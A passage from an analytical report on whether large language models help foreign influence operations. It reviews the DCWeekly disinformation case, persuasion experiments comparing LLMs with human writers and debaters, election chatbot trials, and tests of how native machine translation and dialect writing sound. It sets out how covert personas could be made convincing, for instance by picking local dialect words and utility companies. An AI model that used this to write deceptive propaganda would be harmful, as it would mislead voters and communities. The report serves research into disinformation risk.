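DCWeekly's successes came from about a dozen invented stories, most of them meant to discredit Ukraine. In one, the Ukrainian president's wife had spent $1.1 million at a Cartier shop in New York. It began with a YouTube video of a woman who said she had worked at the shop and lost her job over the visit, but who actually lived in St Petersburg. The story then appeared on African news sites, including Nigeria's *The Nation*, which listed it among its sponsored content. Russian media cited *The Nation*, DCWeekly ran its own version, and social media influencers spread it to millions of viewers.

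Another story claimed that Zelensky had bought two yachts for $75 million. The Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to an article containing the rumour, and Senator Thom Tillis indicated that it had come up among senators discussing aid to Ukraine. These mentions put the story in category five of the Breakout Scale, far above most of the operations in the previous section.

It is hard to credit the LLM with much of this. The evidence in these stories was forged documents and videos with actors, and paid placement and influencers spread the stories. DCWeekly had no social media accounts. A reader who clicked through would have found what looked like a busy newspaper, which may have helped, but Linvill and Warren say the site's contribution to each story is impossible to measure.

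The timing also weakens the case that the LLM made stories spread. A story accusing Prince Andrew of abusing children in Ukraine drew more than 40,000 English-language posts, about twice as many as the Cartier story, and it appeared on DCWeekly almost three weeks before the switch. Six weeks after the switch, a story linking a man who had murdered two Swedish football fans to Ukraine's Azov forces drew about 35 posts. Stories from the same site, made with the same tools, could spread widely or hardly at all, and the difference probably lay in the story and in who chose to repeat it.

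### GPT-3 against real foreign propaganda

DCWeekly cannot show how an LLM compares with foreigners writing in their own words, because its operators had written hardly any of the filler themselves. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that made that comparison.

The study used six articles from covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, that journalists or researchers had uncovered. The articles were 151 to 308 words long and claimed, for example, that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria, or that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. For each topic, the experimenters gave GPT-3 a sentence or two with the original's main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as models of style. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, 18 in all.

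In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each respondent first rated their agreement with the main claims of four articles without reading them, which provided the control figures. They then read articles on the other two topics and rated their agreement with the main claims of those.

| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
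| Original foreign propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without the two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with instructions improved by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, improved instructions and the best of three versions | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles were slightly less persuasive on average than the originals because a few of them were poor. After a person removed the two that did not make the intended claim, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance. A foreign propagandist who reads English reasonably well could do this review, since it only required checking whether each article made its point. Because 16 of the 18 articles were usable, under the cost calculation in Goldstein's 2023 report a reviewer would have to read only about 1.1 articles to find a good one.

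The last row of the table overstates GPT-3's performance. The researchers used the survey results, which a propagandist would not have, to choose the best of three GPT-3 versions of each article, and the highest of three noisy scores tends to be partly luck. They also had only one version of each original to compare it with.

The experiment is unusually direct evidence on cultural competence. The original propagandists had the handicap that LLMs are supposed to remove, and their articles contained typos and grammatical errors. The readers came from the society the operators wanted to influence, and the researchers measured whether they came to agree with the articles' claims, which matters more to an operator than whether an expert would admire the prose. The researchers also asked readers whether the author's first language was English and whether the article was well written and trustworthy.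 GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the originals on all of these questions.

However, the original articles nearly doubled agreement despite their mistakes, and GPT-3's articles were no more persuasive, although they sounded at least as native. Bad English therefore doesn't seem to have held the originals back much, at least among people who were paid to read to the end.

That condition hides much of the harm that bad English does to propaganda. On a real website, readers put off by an odd sentence can leave, and suspicious ones can comment that the author is obviously Russian. In the survey, each person read one article on a topic, with no replies or account history to raise suspicion. Most respondents probably also had no firm opinion about Saudi funding for the border wall, so the article had little existing opinion to overcome. The study covered only English, although later experiments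 have tested other languages and countries. It also included no articles by American writers, so it could show that GPT-3 roughly matched foreign propagandists but not that it matched native writers.

The experiment used GPT-3, a model from 2020, and took place a year before ChatGPT was released. Goldstein and colleagues expected later models to do at least as well, and said their estimates might be a lower bound.

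### How persuasive English-language models have become

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, including Goldstein's, that compared LLMs with many kinds of human persuaders. Together the studies had 17,422 participants and used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, the meta-analysis found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans. The pooled Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the spread of individual answers, was 0.02, a tenth of a conventionally small effect, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

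The results behind the average varied a lot, and about three quarters of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues found signs that LLMs do better in conversation than in a single message, but they had only 12 results and warn that their model may be fitting noise. Most of the participants were Americans.

For single messages, AI still seems to be roughly on par with human writers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI-written text can match the work of human experts. This matters because most influence operations still publish articles and posts. The larger gains have come in conversation, where a model can answer objections.

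In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a human or an AI model argued for one of two answers in a chat window. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker picked the answer they argued for. People followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5 per cent of the time and human persuaders 59.9 per cent. The gap was wider when the persuader argued for the wrong answer, at 45.7 per cent for Claude and 35.4 per cent for humans. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, was more persuasive than the humans only when it argued for wrong answers.

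The models' advantage shrank as the quiz went on. Claude started about 13 points ahead and lost about one point with each question, mainly when it was arguing for wrong answers. After people had confidently rejected one of Claude's false claims, they followed it less on later questions (60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6). Rejecting a human's false claim in the same way made no significant difference. This suggests that an AI persona could lose influence if an operator kept it in the same Facebook group for months, although ten quiz questions in one sitting are limited evidence of what would happen over that time.

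Newer models have also beaten professional campaign material. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In the first, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person made the case. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points. The video on that issue failed to load, so the researchers used an estimate from an earlier study, which was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they adjusted it for differences between the samples.

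In the second experiment, which used models from late 2025, the effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison with advertising is not quite fair, because a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words and a short video can say far less. But a campaign choosing between the two would care about the result, provided it could get voters to talk to a chatbot.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test so far. People in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The AIs included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The humans ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which issues to argue, were paid to do research,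 and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with an unrelated chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was not statistically significant. In a later experiment, the AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children, so its advantage is not limited to opinions reported in surveys.

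The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

An influence operation that uses personas has to accept roughly the same limits, since a supposed retired nurse from Barsnley would not be convincing if she answered every neighbour with a 300-word briefing within a second. But persuading people as well as coached champion debaters do is still a high standard. The debaters moved people about twice as far as ordinary British survey workers did, and most of those workers presumably had all the cultural competence that a foreign operator lacks.

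The participants had signed up for these conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Julie would first have to find neighbours willing to argue with her for that long.

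## Persuasion experiments in more than one language and country

The experiments with GPT-3 and the debating chatbots took place in English, mostly with American or British participants, as was typical. The review *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) summarised several trials of LLM-written political messages, which also concentrated on voters in those two countries.

Persuasion results in English may not hold in other languages, where LLMs may write less well but foreign operators needed more help before they had these tools.

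### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments run before three national elections. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates on a scale from 0 to 100. They also chose the issue that mattered most to them and explained why (in the United States, half chose a personal trait of the candidates instead). They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the candidates, and rated their preference again.

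The American chatbot combined GPT-4o with a system that searched the internet when it needed information. In Canada the researchers used GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models, and in Poland GPT and DeepSeek. They wrote the chatbots' instructions in English for every country, but the chatbots talked to Poles in Polish.

| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Presidential, 2024 | Federal, 2025 | Presidential, 2025 |
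| Candidates | Harris, Trump | Carney, Poilievre | Trzaskowski, Nawrocki |
| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Gap between the opposing chatbots' audiences, in points | 2.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 95 per cent interval | 2.0 to 3.7 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Gap when the chatbots had to avoid facts | not tested | 4.2 | 2.2 |

The gap is the difference in final ratings between people who talked to one candidate's chatbot and people who talked to the other's. In Canada and Poland, each chatbot moved people about five points toward its candidate.

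These are large effects. Canadians who had talked to the pro-Carney chatbot were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Carney than those who had talked to the pro-Poilievre one. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, put the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one point. They note that about a third of the American effect remained a month later, but caution that real voters can ignore a chatbot and hear many competing messages, while the participants had agreed to sit through the conversation.

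### Why Americans moved less

Language does not seem to explain the difference between the countries. Poles, who chatted in Polish, moved almost exactly as far as Canadians, whose published example conversations are in English. Americans also chatted in English and moved much less than either group.

Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 participants who did not already hold an extreme view, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for the proposal ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one arguing against it. That gap is about 20 points larger than the gap in the other American experiment, even though both took place in the same country and language. The American and Polish results differed by far less.

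A more likely explanation is how firmly people had already made up their minds. The researchers' statistical model, which relied mostly on participants' answers before the chat, explained 94 per cent of the variation in final preferences among Americans, but just under 80 per cent in Canada and Poland. Americans had been arguing about Trump for nearly a decade, whereas Carney and Nawrocki were new to national elections and many voters probably still had something to learn about them. Few people in Massachusetts are likely to have had a settled view on licensing psychedelics.

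The experiments' design also explains a little of the difference. Conversations about policy moved Americans by about 3.8 points, compared with about 2 for conversations about personality, and Canadians and Poles discussed only policy. The Canadian and Polish experiments appear to have been added later. The published referee reports, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), discuss a manuscript that covered only the United States, and one referee criticised it for that.

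Still, a comparison between countries cannot isolate the effect of language. The chatbots may have been less persuasive in Polish than in English, while Polish voters were easier to persuade, so that the two differences cancelled out. A cleaner experiment would recruit bilingual people and randomly assign the language of each conversation.

### What the chatbots knew about local politics

Much of the chatbots' persuasive effect came from facts. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to avoid facts, evidence and reasoned argument, the gap shrank by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland. Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot moved Nawrocki's supporters about three points towards his opponent. The researchers found no clear loss of persuasiveness in Poland when they stopped the chatbots from tailoring messages to individuals.

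To use facts well, a chatbot needs knowledge of the country's politics, which is part of the third layer of cultural competence. In one Polish conversation, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot argued that Braun, a rival candidate, might say similar things about immigration but lacked the support to change anything, a point a Polish campaigner could easily have made. A few sentences later, it praised the voter's "89/100 chance of voting", a number from its instructions. A real campaigner would hardly have said that, and a persona that did so on a Polish forum would probably be exposed.

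In the Canadian experiment, the researchers' instructions to the model called the party leaders "presidential" candidates, probably because they had adapted the American text, although Canada has a prime minister and no president. The two Canadian messages that they published do not repeat the error. Two messages are weak evidence, but they suggest that a model can sometimes avoid a cultural mistake in its instructions that would embarrass a foreign operator if a human employee repeated it.

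The chatbots' claims were about as accurate in the Polish-language experiment as in the Canadian one. Lin and colleagues had another AI model with internet search score the claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Under the ordinary instructions, GPT averaged 81 in Canada, DeepSeek 79 and Llama 82, while the two models used in Poland together averaged about 79. Chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate were less accurate in every country, by 22.5 points in the United States, about 6 in Poland and about 3 in Canada.

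The Polish scores deserve some caution. The researchers checked the scoring model against professional fact-checkers on 207 web articles, and against ordinary Americans' judgments of claims from the American experiment. Neither check shows how well the model detects false claims about Polish politics written in Polish.

An operator would not need the most expensive American models to get these results. In Canada, GPT, DeepSeek and Llama did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. In Poland, the Chinese model DeepSeek produced a gap of 11.3 points and GPT produced a gap of 7.6, although the difference between them could be due to chance.

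These experiments do not show that a chatbot can pass for a Pole, because everyone knew they were talking to a machine. It is less clear whether they knew its purpose. Nature Asia (2025), which publicised the study, reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But Lin and colleagues write that they told American participants the AI was neutral and revealed its instructions only afterwards. If so, the American experiment resembled a covert operation in one respect, because people did not know the AI had been instructed to persuade them. However, participants were not asked whether its Polish or English sounded like a local's, and had no reason to consider it.

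### Charity appeals in English and Spanish

Lin and colleagues did not compare the chatbots with human persuaders. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) made that comparison in English and Spanish in *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs*. They asked people in writing-related jobs to write advertisements for the conservation charity WWF and offered bonuses for the most persuasive ones. Thirty-two bilingual writers, half of them native speakers of English and half of Spanish, wrote one advertisement in each language with the help of an LLM. Other writers worked in their native language without help, and the LLM also wrote some advertisements by itself.

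The LLM was a small version of Llama 3.1. In the researchers' tests, it was noticeably better at following instructions and producing persuasive text in English than in Spanish, even though Spanish is one of the best-resourced languages after English.

The writers seem to have noticed that the LLM was weaker in Spanish. Those who started in English asked it to draft English text 28 times in total, while those who had already used it in Spanish did so only 10 times. Biswas and colleagues conclude that a disappointing experience in one language put writers off using the tool in another, where it worked better. These writers knew both languages and could see that the Spanish needed work, but a foreign operator who does not read Spanish might publish it unchanged.

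The researchers then gave £1.50 each to 720 people living in the United States, who read an advertisement in their native language and decided how much of the money to donate. They donated 72p on average. The average donation did not differ detectably between advertisements written by a person, a person with the LLM, and the LLM alone.

The experiment was not sensitive enough to show that the LLM wrote Spanish as persuasively as native speakers did. One group of English speakers read only the charity's official mission statement, and they gave about as much as everyone else. The advertisements therefore probably had little effect on donations, so the amounts given would not have revealed a real difference in the quality of the writing. The only notable exception was that 31 per cent of the people who read English advertisements by unaided human writers gave nothing, compared with 16 per cent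 of those who read the mission statement.

Readers' beliefs about who had written the advertisement mattered more, at least for some of them. Readers who believed an LLM had written it were more likely to give nothing. These beliefs were often wrong. About 57 per cent of readers thought an LLM had written the text when none had been involved, and 54 per cent thought so when one had.

Spanish-speaking women accounted for almost all of this effect. Those who thought a human had written the advertisement gave 94p on average, and 6 per cent of them gave nothing. Those who thought a machine had written it gave 73p, and 23 per cent gave nothing. Spanish-speaking men showed a much smaller difference in the same direction, and English speakers showed none.

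Suspicion may therefore reduce a writer's influence whether or not it is justified, and the effect may vary between communities. But the evidence is weaker than the size of the difference suggests. The researchers did not randomly assign beliefs about authorship, and they asked about those beliefs only after people had decided how much to give. Someone who had just kept the whole £1.50 might have taken comfort in thinking that a machine had made the request. People who disliked an advertisement for other reasons may also have blamed AI for its faults. The pattern appeared in one of several subgroups, so it needs to be replicated.

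If it holds, LLMs don't give foreign operators a clear advantage or disadvantage here. Readers suspected human writers of using AI as often as they suspected the actual AI. A Russian operator would have to worry about sounding like a chatbot as well as sounding foreign, but a native author would also be suspected of using AI.

### A chatbot with a Chinese label

Neither study examined whether it matters where the persuader comes from. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) tested this in *The persuasive power of large language models* by changing only the label on a chatbot. In April 2026 they told some American adults that they would be talking to DiscoveryAI, a new American model, and others that they would be talking to ZhengheAI, a new Chinese one, but both groups talked to GPT-4o.

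Participants debated one of two statements with the chatbot for three rounds, either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. The chatbot always argued against the participant's view. To check that participants had noticed the label, the researchers then asked them to recall the chatbot's name and country. They excluded the 40 who got either wrong, which left 403.

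Participants' average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25 to 36 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the label made no significant difference. Across all 1,209 messages they wrote, participants conceded points to the "Chinese" chatbot as often as to the "American" one. They insulted the chatbot or its origin in only ten messages, six to the "Chinese" chatbot and four to the "American" one.

The study was large enough to rule out a penalty for being Chinese of more than 0.28 standard deviations (about five points, or half the average change), but not a smaller one. The evidence that the label made no difference was weaker for the surveillance topic than for the study as a whole.

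Liu and colleagues conclude that requiring foreign chatbots to disclose their origin might offer little protection against foreign influence. This seems reasonable for chatbots that people knowingly choose to use. It also fits with the popularity of the accounts that openly declared a connection to the US military.

Covert accounts may still gain something from seeming local. An experiment in which each person talks to one chatbot can't measure how much a local disguise helps an operator fake public support or avoid removal. The participants were also paid to talk to the chatbot, whereas people on a local forum can ignore someone they take for a foreigner.

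The label did reduce what the researchers call human-like trust. Before the conversation, participants rated the Chinese chatbot as no less competent than the American one, but they were less inclined to think it honest or concerned for people's well-being. This matters for a persona like Julie, the invented nurse, who depends on her neighbours believing that she cares about them. It hardly matters for a tool, which people can use without that belief.

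An open label also differs from a failed disguise. ZhengheAI's nationality was disclosed, so participants had no deception to resent. People who discover that a neighbour is really a foreign government's employee might reject even the arguments they had previously accepted. The experiment also avoided topics on which China and the United States have opposing interests, such as Taiwan or trade. Liu and colleagues expect that a label might matter more if the chatbot argued for something that would benefit its own country, as influence operations often do.

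They contrast their result with another recent experiment, in which chatbots became less persuasive when people thought the chatbots were politically biased. Americans may care more about whether a speaker belongs to the opposing party than whether the speaker comes from a rival country. If so, a foreign persona would gain more from sounding like a sincere conservative or progressive than from sounding American in general, but it would need to know a good deal about the country to do that convincingly.

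### The missing comparison

To find out how far LLMs have removed the cultural handicap, researchers would need to give the same task to foreign operators working alone, foreign operators with an LLM, and native authors, and then have native readers respond to the results. Suppose the texts by foreigners working alone shift readers' opinions by $F$ points, those by foreigners with an LLM by $F_{\text{AI}}$ and those by native authors by $N$. The share of the handicap that the LLM removes is

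$$\frac{F_{\text{AI}} - F}{N - F}.$$

A result of 1 would mean that foreigners with an LLM had caught up with native authors, and 0 would mean that the LLM had not helped them.

None of the experiments described so far measures all three quantities. Goldstein and colleagues came closest to measuring the first two in their study of foreign propaganda and GPT-3, but the study included no text by native authors. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders but included no foreign operator. They expect persuasive AI to help people who spread disinformation by relieving a shortage of workers, which is a different problem from a shortage of workers who understand the target society.

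Biswas and colleagues had most of what they needed to test whether an LLM makes up for writing in a second language. In each language, second-language writers wrote half of the advertisements that people produced with the LLM, and unaided native writers served as a comparison. But the researchers pooled the native and second-language writers in their results. The writers were also fluent professionals, unlike much of a troll farm's staff, and the topic was a charity that few people object to.

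Even if someone ran the experiment, the answer could be disappointing. If foreigners' clumsy texts already persuade people nearly as well as native texts, $N - F$ in the formula is close to zero, and there was little handicap to remove. This is a real possibility, because clumsy propaganda succeeded in Goldstein's experiment.

Detecting a small difference would also take many participants. The main version of the Polish chatbot experiment had about 520, and the gap between the opposing chatbots still had a margin of error of more than three points either way. The difference between a native Polish article and a very good imitation might well be smaller than that.

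The researchers would also need to ask readers whether they thought the author was a native. Biswas and colleagues asked whether a human or a machine had written the advertisement, but a reader can be sure that the author was human and still think the author was foreign. Native authors can use LLMs too, so a fourth group of natives with an LLM would show whether foreigners had closed the gap or both groups had simply improved.

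There is the least evidence for the languages in which foreign operators were probably most handicapped. Polish and Spanish both have plenty of digital text to train on, so experiments in those languages cannot show how much an LLM helps an operator writing in Kyrgyz. Biswas and colleagues say they chose Spanish partly because it is very hard to find enough bilingual writers for most other languages on Prolific, the website through which they recruited. Researchers who rely on such websites will probably keep testing the languages in which LLMs already perform well.

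## How native machine-written text sounds: translation, dialect and cultural knowledge

Only the GPT-3 persuasion experiment checked whether readers thought the author was a native speaker. Translation researchers and linguists have examined the language more closely, usually by having native speakers mark errors or rate how well a text suits its audience. LLMs do much better on some layers of cultural competence than on others.

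### A complaint about an electricity bill

Suppose someone wants to tell the neighbours, in Spanish: "Check your electricity bill. Mine has doubled, and nobody at the company answers the phone."

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Literal | Revisa tu billete de electricidad. El mío ha doblado, y nadie en la compañía contesta el teléfono. |
| Fluent | Revise su factura de electricidad. La mía se ha duplicado y nadie en la compañía contesta el teléfono. |
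| Mexican | Checa tu recibo de luz. El mío llegó al doble y en la CFE nadie contesta. |
| Argentine | Fijate en la boleta de luz. A mí me vino el doble y en Edesur no atiende nadie. |

The literal version gets the most basic layer wrong, grammar and translation. A *billete* is a banknote or a ticket, and *ha doblado* sounds as if it has turned a corner. The fluent version corrects both mistakes and has no others, but it reads like a notice from a bank because it addresses the neighbour as *usted*, the formal "you", and says *electricidad* where most people at home would say *luz*, "light".

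The next changes are in idiom, dialect and register. A Mexican calls a utility bill a *recibo*, says *checa* for "check" and addresses a neighbour as *tú*. An Argentine calls the bill a *boleta* and uses *vos*. Sometimes the only difference is an accent, as when an Argentine writes *fijate* ("take a look") to a friend and a Mexican writes *fíjate*.

Naming the electricity company takes knowledge of local institutions. The Federal Electricity Commission (CFE), a state company, supplies homes throughout Mexico. Argentina has many suppliers, and Edesur serves only the south of Buenos Aires and its southern suburbs. The name therefore has to fit the persona's identity, which is the last layer. Someone who claims to live in the city of Córdoba, where the provincial company EPEC supplies electricity, should not complain about Edesur.

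Most translation tests count errors, so they would give the fluent version full marks, even though hardly anyone in Mexico or Argentina would write to a neighbour that way.

### Translation

The best-known test is a yearly contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in which research groups and companies translate the same texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round. The organisers deliberately chose difficult material, including opinion columns, social media threads and transcripts of speech. For most languages, professional annotators highlighted the errors in each passage, marked them as minor or major, and scored the passage from 0 to 100. They scored professional translators' work the same way.

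| From English into | Professional translator | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 92.5 |
| Bhojpuri (northern India) | 92.6 | 94.9 | 82.8 |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 87.9 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 76.2 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.2 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 68.0 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 77.0 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because each language had its own annotators. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the professional translators in several large languages and scored below them in some smaller ones. It reached the top group in 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged, while the human translations did so in 6 of the 15 pairs that had them.

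The professionals were not at their best, since nobody edited their work as thoroughly as a publisher would. But they were surely better than most troll farm staff, or than whoever wrote Intergazeta's word-for-word Russian. An operator who needs correct Ukrainian or Serbian can now get it from a general-purpose model, and the result is often better than a hired translator's work.

The choice of model matters far more in small languages. Annotators scored all the systems they judged in Ukrainian between about 80 and 90, but those they judged in Icelandic ranged from 10.5 to 77.6, with Claude 4 at 47.8. An operator who cannot read Icelandic cannot easily tell whether a text belongs near the top or the bottom of that range.

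Machines overtook human translators quite recently. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed the WMT rounds in which annotators had marked errors by type. In 2022 and 2023 the human translation came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 the best system beat it in all three pairs. Humans did better in 2025, coming first or tying for first in six pairs, possibly because the texts were harder and more of the languages were small.

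Kim and colleagues also found at least one error in 19 to 87 per cent of the human-translated passages, depending on the language pair. Professional native text often contains small faults, so an operation can pass as native with imperfect text if it avoids the faults that only a foreigner or a machine would commit. A total score does not separate those faults from the rest.

An operator without native staff might ask a second LLM to proofread the first one's work, but models are surprisingly bad at this. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had linguists in 30 languages write sentences that turned on grammar with no English equivalent, and keep the ones that gave leading models the most trouble. Fifty-three models then judged whether each sentence was correct. The researchers scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

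$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ count the faulty and correct sentences that the model judged rightly, $FP$ counts correct sentences it flagged as faulty, and $FN$ counts faulty ones it let through. Perfect judgment scores 1 and guessing scores 0. The best model managed 0.36, and most were close to guessing.

The models' usual mistake was to accept a faulty sentence. Burkert and colleagues give the example of a model that writes Finnish like a native but accepts a word whose ending breaks vowel harmony, a mistake a child would notice. The test sentences were designed to be unusually hard, so a model would catch far more of the errors in ordinary text. Still, the result supports the worry about foreign reviewers from the 2023 cost calculation, because someone who cannot judge a text also cannot safely rely on a machine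 to judge it.

### Idioms and puns

Recognising idioms is now largely a solved problem for the leading models. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi et al., 2026) tested models on 2,278 idioms that native speakers collected in 18 languages and dialects, including Chinese, Russian, Kazakh, Yoruba and four varieties of Arabic. Each idiom appeared in a sentence and in a short dialogue, and models chose its meaning from four options. Many phrases also appeared with their literal meaning, as when someone really kicks a bucket.

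Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 75 per cent right overall, and GPT-5.2 about 74. Gemini was much more accurate when the phrase was used as an idiom, choosing correctly 98.6 per cent of the time in high-resource languages and 94.8 per cent in low-resource ones. When the speaker meant the phrase literally, its accuracy fell to 40.2 per cent in high-resource languages and 52.9 per cent in low-resource ones. It seems to have learned what the phrases usually mean but given too little weight to the situation. The Telegram accounts that took the Grinch video seriously may have made a similar mistake.

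Choosing a meaning from a list is easier than writing something idiomatic. In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) tested idiomatic writing by asking seven LLMs to translate five American marketing emails, full of puns and seasonal references, for use in 15 places, including Egypt, Mexico, Kenya and Taiwan. Five native speakers living in each place rated the translations from 0 to 3.

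| What raters judged | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Holiday references | 2.20 |
| Cultural concepts, such as "zero-waste" | 2.19 |
| Idioms | 1.65 |
| Puns | 1.45 |
| Whole email, all seven models | 1.68 |
| Whole email, GPT-5 | 2.10 |

GPT-5 came first, though its lead over Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Mistral Medium 3.1 could be due to chance. GPT-5's highest score was 2.38, for how well the email suited the audience.

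These scores probably make models look worse at sounding local than they are. An American pun often has no equivalent in another language, and a good human translator might replace it, but Van Doren and colleagues included no human translations for comparison. An influence operation also doesn't need to preserve someone else's pun, because it can have the model write in Spanish from the start. These ratings don't measure whether the model's own jokes are funny.

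### Dialect and register

Arabic is a hard test of register because people use different versions of it in different settings. Newspapers and officials use Modern Standard Arabic, while an Egyptian chatting online will often write in Egyptian Arabic. A Facebook comment in Modern Standard Arabic can be grammatically correct and still sound too formal, like Julie's "Residents wish to express their indignation".

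Kocmi and colleagues report that systems in the WMT contest tended to make this mistake, producing Modern Standard Arabic when the organisers had asked for Egyptian. People scored 18 machine systems, and nine got less than 4 points out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 77.0, within two points of the professional translator, so a general-purpose model can write good Egyptian. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system in most other languages, scored only 60.6.

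The automatic scoring missed the problem. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first for Egyptian on the automatic measures but received 3.2 points from the human annotators. Automatic measures check meaning and grammar but generally not which variety of a language the text is in. A foreign operator who relied on them could publish formal Arabic believing it was Egyptian dialect.

Machine-written text is worse in smaller dialects. When Almheiri and colleagues built their idiom test, they had GPT-5 draft the dialogues and native speakers correct them. The drafts in Emirati Arabic were almost unusable, and the annotators rewrote nearly all of them. The researchers report no such trouble with the Egyptian, Moroccan and Syrian dialects. Each dialogue had to include a particular idiom, sometimes in its literal sense, so GPT-5 may write a plain Emirati comment better than this suggests.

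There is less evidence on regional Spanish. Raters in Mexico gave the marketing emails lower marks than raters in Taiwan gave theirs, but the raters themselves may account for the difference, and Van Doren and colleagues tested no other country's Spanish. Their ratings cannot show whether a model distinguishes *recibo* from *boleta*. Van Doren and colleagues did at least tell each model which country the email was for. A prompt that asks only for "Spanish" gives a model no reason to prefer either word.

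### What models know about a country

Researchers published two well-known tests of everyday cultural knowledge in 2024. For one of them, BLEnD, Myung and colleagues asked people in 16 countries and regions the same kinds of question about food, festivals, school and work, and collected more than 52,000 question-answer pairs in 13 languages. In one version of the test, a model answers in its own words, and its answer counts as correct if it matches one that local people gave. The model therefore has to know what people there would say, even if an encyclopaedia gives a different answer.

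GPT-4, the best model at the time, scored up to 57 percentage points higher for well-covered countries than for poorly covered ones. Models usually did better in the local language when it had plenty of digital text, but did better in English for countries with low-resource languages. A model may therefore be able to give facts about Ethiopia in English that it cannot express in good Amharic.

For CulturalBench, by Chiu and colleagues, people wrote more than 1,200 questions about 45 regions, and five other people checked each one. The easy version is multiple choice with four answers, so guessing scores 25 per cent. In the hard version, the model judges each of the four answers separately as true or false and gets credit only if all four judgments are right, so guessing scores $(1/2)^4$, or about 6 per cent. People scored more than 92 per cent, and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 61.5 per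 cent on the hard version. Models often went wrong when several answers were correct, because they tended to choose only one, and they were weakest on South America and the Middle East.

Both results are for models from 2024, and their successors have almost certainly improved. The tests also cover much less than an influence operation needs. Knowing that Argentines eat gnocchi on the 29th of the month shows general familiarity with the country, but Julie's neighbours care about a hospital in Barnsley, which no national quiz covers. But an operator can give a model the local news to work from, as DCWeekly did with Fox News articles, so that the model relies much less on what it learned in training.

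### Whether natives can spot machine text

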